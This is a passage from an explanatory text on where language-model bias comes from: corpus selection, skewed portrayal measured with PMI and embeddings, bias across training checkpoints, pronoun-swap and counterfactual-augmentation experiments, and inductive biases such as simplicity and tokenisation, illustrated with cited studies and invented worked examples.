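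These results fit the selection account but do not establish it. Writers may simply mention men more often when they describe the past, which would be a skew in portrayal rather than in selection. Another of McMilin's comparisons, between RoBERTa and BERT, comes closer to a test. RoBERTa was trained on Reddit-linked pages and BERT was not, and the names of Reddit forums affected female pronouns much more in RoBERTa (a correlation of 0.34, against 0.05 in BERT). But RoBERTa also had other training data that BERT lacked, and some forum names suggest a gender.

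The correlation matters most when a sentence doesn't specify the person's gender. McMilin (2022), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, inserted early and late dates into sentences about a doctor. When the pronoun clearly referred to "the man", the dates moved RoBERTa's prediction by only 0.1 on the paper's scale. When "someone" replaced "the man", they moved it by 16.4. A later version of the paper also tested GPT-4 Turbo Preview, a model from early 2024. Across models that varied a thousandfold in size, the number of parameters had little effect on the correlations, while post-training seemed to have the most.

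### Would the whole web be unbiased?

If a corpus contained every public web page, with no sites refusing collection and no filters, some skews would disappear. Pages in African American English would no longer be removed at several times the usual rate. The corpus would keep as large a share of home inspectors' writing as of news correspondents', and a nurse's blog would not be penalized for including paragraphs in Tagalog.

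Even without filtering, the training data would be skewed, because some skews arise before any filter runs. People who publish constantly would still be overrepresented, while the data would lack private messages, most conversation, and anything from people who publish nothing. Encyclopedias would still have few entries on women born in 1820, so the correlation between date and gender would remain. Without deduplication, the people who copied text most often would also account for more of the data.

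Deas and colleagues found that the share of documents classed as African American English is about 200 times larger in RedPajama-v2 than in FineWeb-Edu, but even in RedPajama-v2 it is below 2 in 1,000. Among texts in the dialect, most of the filters they tested scored transcripts of natural conversation above song lyrics and tweets, but few such transcripts are online. They conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering.

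The unfiltered corpus would have no selection bias as a sample of what people publish on the web, but it would still be badly skewed as a sample of the people who might use a language model. Only text from outside the public web could correct that skew, and collecting it has its own risks. Deas and colleagues warn that gathering more African American English without its speakers' consent could expose private information or spread caricatures of the dialect. They also cite Finch and colleagues (2025), who found that African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, so a model may need to understand a dialect that its users do not want it to write.

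## Representation bias: how groups appear in the text and in the model

Researchers use "representation bias" for three things that need separate evidence. A group may be scarce in the training corpus, so a model has few examples to learn from. Writers may portray a group in a skewed way, however often they mention it. A trained model may also encode either problem in its vectors, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words and passages. Anyone with the corpus can count mentions and check portrayals, but finding out what the vectors encode requires testing the model itself.

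### Errors from scarcity, stereotypes from portrayal

Language models tend to make more errors on subjects that appear rarely in their training text. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) introduced Pythia, a family of open models trained on public text in a known order, so researchers can count what each model had been trained on at any point. They asked the models to multiply pairs of numbers, and compared accuracy on the 10% of numbers that appeared most often in the text with accuracy on the rarest 10%. For the largest model, given four worked examples before each question, the gap grew from 13 percentage points early in training to 76 at the end. Part of the gap may arise because small and round numbers are both more common and easier to multiply. But the larger models also answered trivia questions more accurately when the names involved had appeared more often in the text. Models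 would presumably answer questions about the history of a small ethnic group poorly for the same reason.

Skewed portrayal of a group tends to produce stereotypes. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. They gave each applicant one of 32 names, half of them female, matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. Within the same occupation, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. Women are not scarce in web text, and adding more text that depicts them as young would not reduce this bias.

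Scarce data and stereotypes also cause different kinds of errors. A model trained on little text about a town may overestimate or underestimate its population, whereas a stereotype skews the output in the same direction every time. Scarce data can still lead to stereotyping, because a model trained on almost no text about a particular woman has little to draw on besides the usual portrayal of women.

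### From co-occurrence to association

A language model can learn to associate engineers with men from the many web pages that refer to an engineer as "he", even though few pages state that engineers are men.

Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "The engineer said he would check the bridge." Pretraining on it adjusts the model's parameters to make "he" more likely after "The engineer said". Some of these parameters make up the vector for "engineer", which the model uses wherever the word occurs, so the change also affects sentences outside the corpus. A sentence with "she" has the opposite effect, and after many thousands of sentences the vector reflects the balance between the two. Words used in similar sentences, such as "engineer" and "mechanic", get similar adjustments and end up with similar vectors. A rare occupation can therefore acquire a gender association mostly from more common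 occupations that appear in similar sentences.

Raw counts of co-occurrence are a poor measure of such a link, because "he" is common everywhere. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the probability that a passage contains the word x, and p(x, y) is the probability that it contains both x and y. If the words are independent, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. With logarithms to base 2, a PMI of 1 means the pair is twice as common as it would be by chance, and a PMI of −1 means half as common.

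An invented corpus contains 10,000 short passages, 100 of which mention an engineer. As in the earlier example, the engineer is "he" in 78 of these passages and "she" in 22.

| Word | Passages with the word | Expected with "engineer" by chance | Actually with "engineer" | PMI with "engineer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 3,900 | 39 | 78 | 1 |
| she | 2,200 | 22 | 22 | 0 |

For "he", p(x, y) is 0.0078 and p(x)p(y) is 0.39 × 0.01 = 0.0039, so the PMI is log₂ 2 = 1. Near "engineer", "he" outnumbers "she" by about 3.5 to 1. A factor of 1.8 comes from scarcity, because "he" is more frequent than "she" throughout the corpus. The remaining factor of 2 comes from portrayal, the specific link between "he" and engineering.

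PMI does not account for what a sentence asserts, so "Italians are not lazy" strengthens the measured link between Italians and laziness. It is also unreliable for rare words. If a job title appeared in only one passage, and that passage happened to contain "he", its PMI with "he" would be 1.4, higher than for "engineer" but based on a single passage.

### Word vectors

The best-known demonstration that training turns such statistics into associations predates today's language models. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan studied word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Word embeddings are closely related to PMI, and Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that one popular method of computing them in effect compresses a large table of PMI values.

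Two words count as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. The cosine of the angle between the vectors measures this, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For a word w and two sets of words A and B, such as male and female terms, Caliskan and colleagues computed

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b),

where a runs over the words in A and b over those in B. If "engineer" had an average cosine of 0.40 with the male terms and 0.25 with the female ones, its score would be 0.15. Their test compares the scores of two groups of words, then reshuffles the groups at random to see how often a difference as large would arise by chance.

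In word vectors computed from web text, flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, a harmless association. But names common among white Americans were also closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans, and men's names were closer to words about careers while women's were closer to words about family. The vectors also reflected employment patterns accurately, in that occupations closer to female terms tended to have a larger share of women in their workforce. Because the same calculation picks up both prejudices and facts, the score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

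Current language models compute a new vector for a word in every context, so researchers now more often test them by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences.

### When a model acquires its associations

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They followed three sizes of OLMo 2, an earlier generation of the Olmo models, from the start of pretraining to the finished assistant. Their main tests were a revised version of CrowS-Pairs and a similar test, StereoSet. In one pair of sentences, the first says Italy is full of lazy people and the second says it is full of diligent people. The score is again the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, here after adjusting for length.

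The smallest OLMo 2 model, with a billion parameters, acquired most of its bias in the first 130,000 training steps, or 6.8% of pretraining. Its overall CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% before training to 58.1% at that point, and reached 59.7% at the end of pretraining. Nearly two-thirds of the total rise came in the first 10,000 steps, or 0.5% of pretraining. The table gives the scores for some of the ten types of stereotype.

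| Type of stereotype | Untrained model | End of pretraining | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 46.1% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Disability | 52.3% | 75.4% | 70.8% |
| Socioeconomic status | 47.4% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Gender | 56.9% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| Race | 52.6% | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| Religion | 20.7% | 43.2% | 44.1% |

An untrained model has random parameters and cannot hold any stereotype, so the first column gives a baseline for the test. For religion the baseline is 21%, far below the nominal ideal of 50%, probably because of the length and wording of the sentences. The final score of 44% is 23 points above the baseline, although on its own it might look like a preference against religious stereotypes. On this test, the change during training is probably a better guide to bias than the distance from 50%.

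To check whether the preferences came from the corpus, Yahia and colleagues computed PMI in samples of the models' training text. They counted two words as co-occurring if they appeared within 40 words of each other. For each test pair, they subtracted one PMI value from another, for example PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent). They then measured how well this difference predicted the model's preference across all pairs, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. They found no positive correlation at the start of training. From step 2,000 onward, the correlation was consistently positive and statistically significant on both tests, for the smallest OLMo 2 model and for a Pythia model of similar size. In OLMo 2 it remained fairly stable through the later stages of training. Most types of bias showed a positive correlation when analysed separately.

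This is good evidence that the models' preferences follow the text from one sentence pair to the next. The researchers also argue that models acquire stereotypes as they learn language in general, but the evidence for this is weaker. The CrowS-Pairs score correlated strongly (0.89 to 0.96 across various sets of checkpoints) with how well the models predicted the last word of a story passage, but any two quantities that rise early in training and then level off will correlate strongly.

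### Random seeds and data recipes

Chance has some effect on measured bias. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters, trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds, which determine the starting parameters and other arbitrary choices. The models' final CrowS-Pairs scores differed by up to 3.9 percentage points. On stereotypes about physical appearance they differed by up to 19.4 points, but that category contains only 72 pairs, so the difference amounts to 14 pairs. No seed was reliably the least biased.

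The choice of ordinary web sources also mattered less than one might expect. The researchers compared 25 models with a billion parameters each, whose data recipes differed in their sources, quality filters and proportions of two open corpora, Dolma and DCLM. The models had broadly similar profiles of bias, and the differences followed no simple rule:

- Leaving Reddit out of Dolma brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions.
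- Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.
- A blend of three parts DCLM to one part Dolma scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than DCLM alone (61.9%) or Dolma alone (61.0%).

Many of these differences are no larger than those between seeds, so some may be noise. Mixing and filtering the usual sources doesn't look like a dependable way to remove stereotypes that all the sources share.

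### What post-training leaves in place

The overall CrowS-Pairs score of the smallest OLMo 2 model was 59.7% both before and after post-training. The same score could still conceal a change inside the model, so Yahia and colleagues used activation patching, a technique for locating the internal states that produce a behaviour. It takes three runs on the same sentence. In the clean run, the researchers record the model's internal state at every layer and token. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vector for the group word, such as "Italy", which disrupts the preference for the stereotyped sentence. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore the clean state at one place, and see how much of the preference returns:

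recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Each term is the average difference in log-probability between the stereotyped sentence and its opposite. If the difference is 0.20 in the clean run, 0.05 with the noise and 0.17 after patching, then patching that place recovers 80% of what the noise removed.

Yahia and colleagues applied the technique to the base and assistant versions of three small models, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. The same places in each model mattered before and after post-training. The researchers then transplanted states between versions, repairing an assistant with a state recorded in its base model and vice versa. The transplants recovered about as much of the preference as the model's own states did, so the two versions appear to represent the stereotypes in much the same way. Post-training changed the strength of the preference modestly and in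 no consistent direction. For stereotypes about occupations, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

The experiments show only that the post-training these developers used left the associations in place, in models with no more than 1.5 billion parameters in the patching experiments and 13 billion in the others. A post-training method designed to remove stereotypes might do better, so this evidence doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining. The tests also measure the probability a model assigns to a given sentence, and an assistant may still have an association without expressing it in its answers.

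### Swapping the pronouns

A correlation with PMI does not prove that the word counts cause the preferences. Pages where "he" appears near "engineer" may also differ from other pages in ways that could influence the model. Biderman and colleagues therefore changed the counts directly. They took Pythia models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated the last 7% of each model's training from a checkpoint. They used the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For one model, they also tried this with the last 21%.

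Their main test was an adapted version of WinoBias, in which the model chooses between "him" and "her" for a person in a stereotypically male or female occupation. At every size, the retrained model chose the stereotyped pronoun less often than the original did. The largest model went from choosing it more than half the time to choosing it less than half the time. CrowS-Pairs scores for gender also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, although these scores fluctuated considerably during training. The retrained models predicted ordinary text nearly as well as the originals.

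Only the pronouns differed, so they must have caused the change. The experiment also qualifies the finding that models acquire their biases early. A small amount of different text near the end of pretraining was enough to shift the model's associations, so early associations may otherwise stay stable because the text keeps reinforcing them.

The swap went in only one direction, however, so it made men scarce in the text as well as changing how occupations were portrayed. A model could have lowered its WinoBias score by favouring "her" for everybody. If half the occupations in the test are stereotypically female, a model that always answered "her" would score 50%, which counts as unbiased, without having learned anything about who does which job. This probably doesn't fully explain the result for the largest model, which scored below 50%.

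### Counterfactual data augmentation

Counterfactual data augmentation applies the same idea in both directions, and it is the remedy that most directly addresses skewed portrayal. For each sentence with gendered words, the developer adds a copy with the genders reversed. In the invented corpus, adding female versions of the 78 passages about male engineers and male versions of the 22 about female engineers makes 100 of each. "He" and "she" also become equally common in the corpus as a whole. Their PMI with "engineer" is then the same, so the pronouns give a model no basis for linking engineers more strongly to either gender.

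This makes an even split the reference distribution. A developer who wanted to match a labour market in which 30% of engineers are women could instead swap the pronouns in only 8 of the 78 passages about men.

The method works best when a portrayal depends on a few words that can be swapped. Reversing the genders in a biography of a pope or a description of childbirth produces false sentences. Names have to change along with pronouns, and many languages also mark gender on adjectives or verbs. A stereotype about lazy Italians has no obvious counterpart, so the developer would have to decide which nationality to substitute.

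The method also does not supply what writers have left out. Changing a male engineer to a woman in a copied passage gives the model an example of a woman in that role, but it adds nothing about women's working lives, which only new text can provide.

### Does the text match the world?

One objection to such remedies is that a language model should describe the world as it is. If 70% of engineers are men, a model that portrays 70% of them as men is accurate, and balancing the pronouns makes it less accurate. The word vectors that tracked women's real share of occupations lend this objection some support. Guilbeault and colleagues also cite researchers who think common stereotypes spread because they are largely accurate.

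The objection assumes that the text matches the world. Age is a good way to check because it is measured in units nobody disputes. US census data since 2009 show no clear age difference between working women and men, and workers in occupations with more women are not systematically younger. Guilbeault and colleagues compared these figures with nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, and women appeared younger than men in every collection. In the production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but men appeared older in Google's images.

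Some of these gaps may exist in the industry itself. Female celebrities on IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones, which probably reflects who the entertainment industry hires. The images of ordinary occupations are better evidence that media portrayals differ from reality.

For text, the researchers placed 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", on two scales inside GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, one from female to male and one from young to old. Categories closer to the male end also tended to be closer to the old end, with a correlation of 0.87, and eight other language models showed similar patterns. These are measurements of models, not of the training text, so they cannot separate bias in that text from bias added by training. The similar skew in images suggests that at least some of the bias comes from the source material.

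The skew can affect judgments, though the effects are sometimes small and don't always disadvantage women. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to score résumés it had written, it gave older applicants higher scores, and age helped men more than women by about 0.04 points per year on a 100-point scale. That difference would matter mostly in close rankings. Young women scored higher than young men. The images had a stronger effect in an experiment with 459 people. Participants who had just looked up a picture of a woman in an occupation estimated the average age in that occupation to be 5.5 years lower than those who had looked up a picture of a man.

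### Diseases in the text and in the population

A similar check is possible in medicine. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often 89 diseases appeared near words for different genders and racial groups in the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models. For 15 of the diseases, they also had consistent official figures on how common the disease is in each group in the United States. The two sexes are about equally numerous, so comparing them is fairly simple. The ratios below come from these counts and rates.

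| Condition | Male mentions per female mention in the Pile | Male rate divided by female rate in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis | 1.15 | 0.45 |
| Asthma | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| Mental illness | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| Covid-19 | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| Heart attack | 1.29 | 1.90 |

The text mentions men more often than women for 13 of the 15 conditions, including four of the six that are more common in women. It reflects some real differences, such as men's higher rate of heart attacks, but it understates them and overrepresents men in general.

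The gap looks far larger for race, but the comparison is less fair. Terms for white people appeared near diabetes 129,358 times and terms for Indigenous people 13,062 times, a ratio of 10 to 1, although the Indigenous rate of diabetes was 2.7 times as high. The United States has roughly 50 white residents for every Indigenous one, counting only people who report a single race. At those rates, it would have about 18 white patients for every Indigenous patient, so a corpus that mentioned every patient once would be even more lopsided than the Pile. A low count therefore does not prove that writers neglect a group's illness, though it may still leave a model with too little to learn from. The counts also include phrases such as "white blood cells", because separating them would have taken too much computing.

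Chen and colleagues then had models score sentences such as "Diabetes patients are usually Hispanic in America" and used the scores to rank the groups for each disease. They compared these rankings with real rates using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Across the publicly available models they tested, including versions with post-training or extra medical training, no average exceeded 0.33, and the median was −0.05. The wording of the test sentences partly explains these low values. White people can make up most American diabetes patients while having the lowest rate of the five groups, so a model that scored "usually white" highest would not be wrong.

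The models' rankings also depended on factors unrelated to disease. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, put Asian patients first and Hispanic patients last for all 15 conditions. Its predecessor, Llama 2 70B, ranked Black patients first for 70 of the 89 diseases when the sentences were in English, but ranked white patients first for all 89 when they were in Chinese. Rankings like these probably reflect how readily a model produces each group's name in a given sentence more than what it has learned about medicine.

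The Pythia models' rankings usually matched the Pile more closely than they matched real disease rates, especially on gender, but they matched it poorly on which racial group came first. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, whereas Indigenous people were the second least mentioned group in the Pile for 86 of the 89 diseases. Co-occurrence influences a model's associations, as the PMI results show, but raw counts alone are not enough to predict those associations.

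*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) makes a similar comparison for GPT-4, a commercial model. It compares the model's outputs with actual disease rates and datasets that developers often use, which are only a proxy for GPT-4's training data.

Specialist text is not necessarily more accurate. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) describes models trained on a healthcare corpus of 89 billion tokens. In a test of opioid prescribing, these models overprescribed for American Indian, Alaska Native, Middle Eastern and North African patients and underprescribed for elderly patients. Models trained on general web text had different biases.

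### What accuracy would require

Text misrepresents the world partly because people write about what they find worth mentioning. A journalist may write "male nurse" but has little reason to write "female nurse", so the frequency of "male nurse" reflects how surprising writers find male nurses more than how many work in hospitals. An accurate model of the text will reproduce such habits, so anyone who wants a model to match the world has to compare it with data about the world.

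In medicine, a model trained to treat all groups alike would omit useful information, because a doctor needs to know that diabetes is more common in some groups than in others. Official health statistics would be a better reference than either an even split between groups or the number of mentions in a corpus.

Even a statistic that is correct for a group may not be a good basis for describing one member. If women in some occupation really were 1.6 years younger on average, that would not justify giving an applicant a later graduation date because of her name, since a résumé should contain her own dates.

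## Inductive bias: what the learning method adds

Most of the sentences a language model has to continue are not in its training data, so the learning method has to generalise. Different methods generalise differently, even when a developer has carefully chosen the training text and balanced its portrayal of people.

### Why learning needs a preference

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of inductive bias in 1980. As Gordon and Desjardins quote it in a survey, a bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from fitting the examples.

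Mitchell argued that every learner needs a bias of this kind, and an invented corpus of four sentences shows why. Each sentence mentions a person's job, workplace and shift, and then uses a pronoun.

| Job | Workplace | Shift | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Building site | Day | he |
| Engineer | Building site | Night | he |
| Nurse | Hospital | Day | she |
| Nurse | Hospital | Night | she |

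One rule that fits all four sentences is that engineers are "he" and nurses are "she". Another is that people on building sites are "he" and people in hospitals are "she". The two rules give different pronouns for an engineer who works in a hospital, and a thousand more sentences like these would not show which rule to use.

Taking a vote among all possible rules doesn't help either. Two jobs, two workplaces and two shifts make eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for assigning one of the two pronouns to each combination. The corpus fixes the pronoun for four combinations, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 rules. For an engineer on the day shift in a hospital, eight of these rules give "he" and eight give "she", and the same tie occurs for every other combination missing from the corpus. A learner that treated all 16 rules alike could reproduce the pronouns in its data but would have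 to guess the others at random.

In language models, the preferences that break such ties come from the design. *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025) mentions the attention mechanism, which controls how much each earlier token affects a prediction, the reuse of parameters, and the procedure that adjusts those parameters. Gordon and Desjardins divide inductive biases into "representational" and "procedural", but their representational bias is unrelated to how text represents social groups.

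A preference for job titles over workplaces when predicting pronouns is morally neutral in itself, but it leads to unequal treatment if the resulting rules work less well for one group than for another. Suppose most engineers in hospitals are women. A learner that predicts "he" for engineers wherever they work will get most of the hospital engineers' pronouns wrong while getting those of men on building sites right.

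### Simple patterns and frequent patterns

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, which is called simplicity bias. This is often useful, because simple rules are more likely to hold for new cases. But Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, cite work that attributes models' reliance on misleading shortcuts to this bias. In text, the word "engineer" is a simple cue for "he". If a story introduces Maria in its first sentence and refers to her as "the engineer" in its fourth, connecting the two takes more steps, and a model that relies on the simple cue will call her "he".

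Training favors frequent patterns because the loss adds up errors over the whole corpus. Suppose that learning either of two patterns would reduce the loss by the same amount per occurrence. If one occurs once in a thousand tokens and the other once in a million, learning the first reduces the total loss a thousand times as much. A model with limited capacity will therefore tend to learn the common pattern instead of the rare one.

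Many learning methods also rely on a general pattern when they have few examples. Imagine a corpus that mentions lighthouse engineers five times, three of them as "she", while 22% of engineers in general are "she". A learning method might in effect add 20 imaginary examples that follow the general pattern. Its estimate for lighthouse engineers would then be (3 + 4.4) / (5 + 20), or about 30%, half the 60% in the corpus. With 5,000 mentions in the same proportions, the estimate would be almost 60%. Using the general pattern is reasonable, since five mentions are weak evidence, but it mainly affects estimates for people whom writers seldom mention.

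### Rare names in pieces

Before training starts, a tokeniser divides the text into tokens. One popular method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often, merges them into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common names therefore tend to become single tokens, while rare names remain split into several. If most of the text used to build the tokeniser is English, this method merges English letter sequences first, and a paragraph of Tagalog will usually need more tokens than an English one of the same length.

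If the tokeniser splits a name in two, the name's probability is that of the first piece multiplied by that of the second piece given the first. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, prove that a perfect model would give the name the same probability whether or not the tokeniser had split it. An untrained model gives the split name a much lower probability. For example, if it has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and gives each the same probability, a name in one piece has a probability of 1 in 32,000, and a name in two pieces has a probability 32,000 times lower.

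Lesci and colleagues measured how much of this handicap remains after training by using the fact that the tokeniser adds tokens in ranked order and stops at an arbitrary point. Strings just before the cut-off are much like those just after it, so a jump in probability there must come mostly from the tokeniser. Being a single token made a string up to 17 times more likely in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, and about 2.7 times more likely in models with 850 million. The effect may be smaller still in today's much larger models.

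These measurements cover strings in general and don't compare languages or names from different ethnic groups. If they apply to names, a model that picks a name for a character will choose rare names even less often than they appear in the corpus, because those names are split into several tokens.

### Equal data and unequal accuracy

Bell and Sagun tested whether simplicity bias can put a group at a disadvantage when the data are balanced. They used image classifiers, for which a researcher can control the data far more tightly than for a language model. Their measure compares two ways of training:

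k = d / d̃

Here d̃ is the gap in accuracy between two models that each train on one group alone, and d is the gap between the groups for a single model trained on both. If k is above 1, training on both groups widens the gap, an effect Bell and Sagun call difficulty amplification. Bias amplification is instead measured by comparing a model's outputs with its corpus.

One experiment used two sorting tasks as its "groups", an easy one (telling flowers from aquatic mammals) and a hard one (telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores). The researchers combined the tasks into one, with equal numbers of images from each and no link between group and correct answer. A standard network, ResNet-18, eventually classified every training image correctly. On new images, it did worse on the hard group, and the gap between the groups was wider than after training on each task separately.

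Across 30 such combinations, k was 1.19 (± 0.12) for ResNet-18 and 0.84 (± 0.04) for LeNet, an older and simpler network. A gap of 10 percentage points under separate training would grow to about 12 points with ResNet-18 and shrink to about 8 with LeNet. The widening with ResNet-18 is modest, but the difference between the networks is fairly clear. LeNet's smaller gap does not make it the better choice, because its overall accuracy was poor and it may have failed on both groups.

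The researchers found similar effects with photographs of people. They trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from faces, using equal numbers of images for each racial label and the same mix of ages. The network was least accurate on faces labelled as Black, and in all but one comparison with another group the gap was wider than under separate training. For faces labelled as white, the gaps were narrower than under separate training. When the researchers added images of Black faces until they outnumbered each other group by about 1.6 to 1, the accuracy gap for Black faces shrank.

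These results do not carry over directly to language models, which learn a different task from far more varied data. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, later derived the same effect mathematically for a simple linear model, so it is not limited to images.

### Stereotypes about invented groups

A bolder claim is that language models can acquire biases absent from their training data. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) give two examples in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*. One is a hiring game from *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, in which Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to fill 40 vacancies in a fictional city. Each vacancy had one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. After each choice, they told the model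 whether the hire had succeeded. Every hire had a 90% chance of success, regardless of group or job.

The jobs fell into four classes, with doctors in one and janitors in another. Wu and colleagues measured how strongly a model confined each group to particular classes with a stratification index,

SI = 2 − average of H(p_g), with H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p_g is the distribution of group g's hires over the four classes. The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly and 2 if each group works in only one class. Random hiring scored 0.25, because 40 hires are too few to come out perfectly even. People who had played the game scored 0.84, and leading models of 2025 averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models tended to stratify more than their predecessors.

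A recruiter could produce such results simply by hiring from the same group for a class of jobs until a hire fails. With about ten vacancies in each class, the first group hired has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of filling them all. This habit doesn't lower the recruiter's expected score, since every strategy earns 36 points on average. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, so that sticking with one group no longer looked like a winning strategy, stratification generally fell. A bonus for hiring a greater variety of people reduced stratification in nearly all the models to below the level expected from random hiring.

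Two checks suggest that the models were not relying on associations from their training data, such as one between Tufa and doctors. First, the jobs each group ended up in varied from run to run about as much as they did with human players. Second, Wu and colleagues gave the models single vacancies with no earlier results, 400 for each model and prompt style, and the stratification index stayed between 0.03 and 0.23. They took this as evidence of no prior association because it was below the 0.25 for random hiring.

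That comparison is too lenient. The 0.25 comes from 40 choices, and chance produces much less unevenness in 400. A model choosing at random, with equal odds for all four groups, would score about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4, answering without reasoning first, scored 0.23. It also varied least from run to run, so some of its high score in the main game may reflect an initial leaning. The evidence is much better for Qwen 2.5-72B, a Chinese open model. When it reasoned before answering, it started at 0.03, close to chance, and still reached 0.89 in the full game.

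The particular stereotypes therefore probably came from the game, at least in some models. The tendency to generalise from a few results is harder to trace. The training corpus contains many examples of people judging a group by one or two of its members, and the game and its group names come from earlier research on people. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, described how people form false stereotypes in this way, and a model might imitate the behaviour such papers describe. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that two models copied other people's reported behaviour even when the reports clearly contained no information about those people's preferences. They warn that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling for models.

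Imitation does not easily explain why models stratified so much more than people. One of Wu's co-authors pointed instead to how models are made, saying that generalising from limited data is "a lot of what they're optimized for", according to Tech Brew. Bias can also arise from interaction between models. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports strong collective biases in groups of model agents that showed no bias individually.

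### A preference for model-written text

Marin-Llobet and colleagues' other example is that language models prefer text written by language models. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Because some models favour whichever option comes first, the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They also asked 13 research assistants to choose without knowing who had written what.

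| Item | Models choosing GPT-4's version | People choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The reference distribution here is human choice. If GPT-4 had simply written better descriptions, people should have preferred them about as often as models did. For products, the gap between models and people is too large to dismiss, even with so few human participants. For films, the gap is small, and it disappeared when the text was by the older GPT-3.5 (56% for models, 57% for people).

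Marin-Llobet and colleagues consider this preference unlikely to come from training data, but Laurito and colleagues leave its source open, and the experiment does not rule out training data. Models may rate human text lower when it contains signs of a low-status background, which would be an ordinary social bias learned from the corpus. They may also have learned from the corpus that good products tend to have polished descriptions. Post-training could also have produced the preference, if the people who rated example answers rewarded the style that models now write in. The research assistants' dislike of GPT-4's product descriptions is only weak evidence against this, since they were different people doing a different task.

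According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026), models that screen job applicants tend to prefer résumés they generated themselves, even over those generated by competing models. A general preference for polished writing would not explain this. But competing models also differ in their training data, so the result does not show whether the preference comes from the data or the learning method. To find out, researchers would have to train models on the same text using different learning methods.

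### Is the data the cause?

People who trace a model's bias to its data usually observe that the corpus and the model's outputs are skewed in the same direction, then infer that the first skew caused the second. Both skews are well established for the pronouns used with engineers. The resemblance alone does not prove causation, but an experiment can. When Biderman and colleagues swapped the pronouns in the last part of the training text, the models' choices changed.

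The training data are a cause of a model's bias, but they don't fully determine what it learns, so it doesn't follow that they are the only cause or that cleaning them is the whole remedy. In the four-sentence corpus, a learner that relies more on job titles and one that relies more on workplaces make opposite predictions about the hospital engineer. On the same images, ResNet-18 widened the gap between groups and LeNet narrowed it. Even with the data and method fixed, changing the random seed alters a model's measured bias somewhat.

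A defender of the argument could reply, often correctly, that the learning method would do no harm if the corpus were balanced. The invented figures below allow for this and show the share of women among engineers in a model's stories, for two learning methods and two corpora.

| Corpus | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 22% women | 20% | 12% |
| 50% women | 50% | 50% |

A model trained with method B on the skewed corpus is 38 percentage points short of an even split. Balancing the corpus would close the whole gap, while switching to method A would close 8 points of it. These effects add up to 46 points, more than the gap, so the bias can't be divided into a percentage due to the data and a percentage due to the method. A developer can only ask what a particular change would achieve with everything else held fixed.

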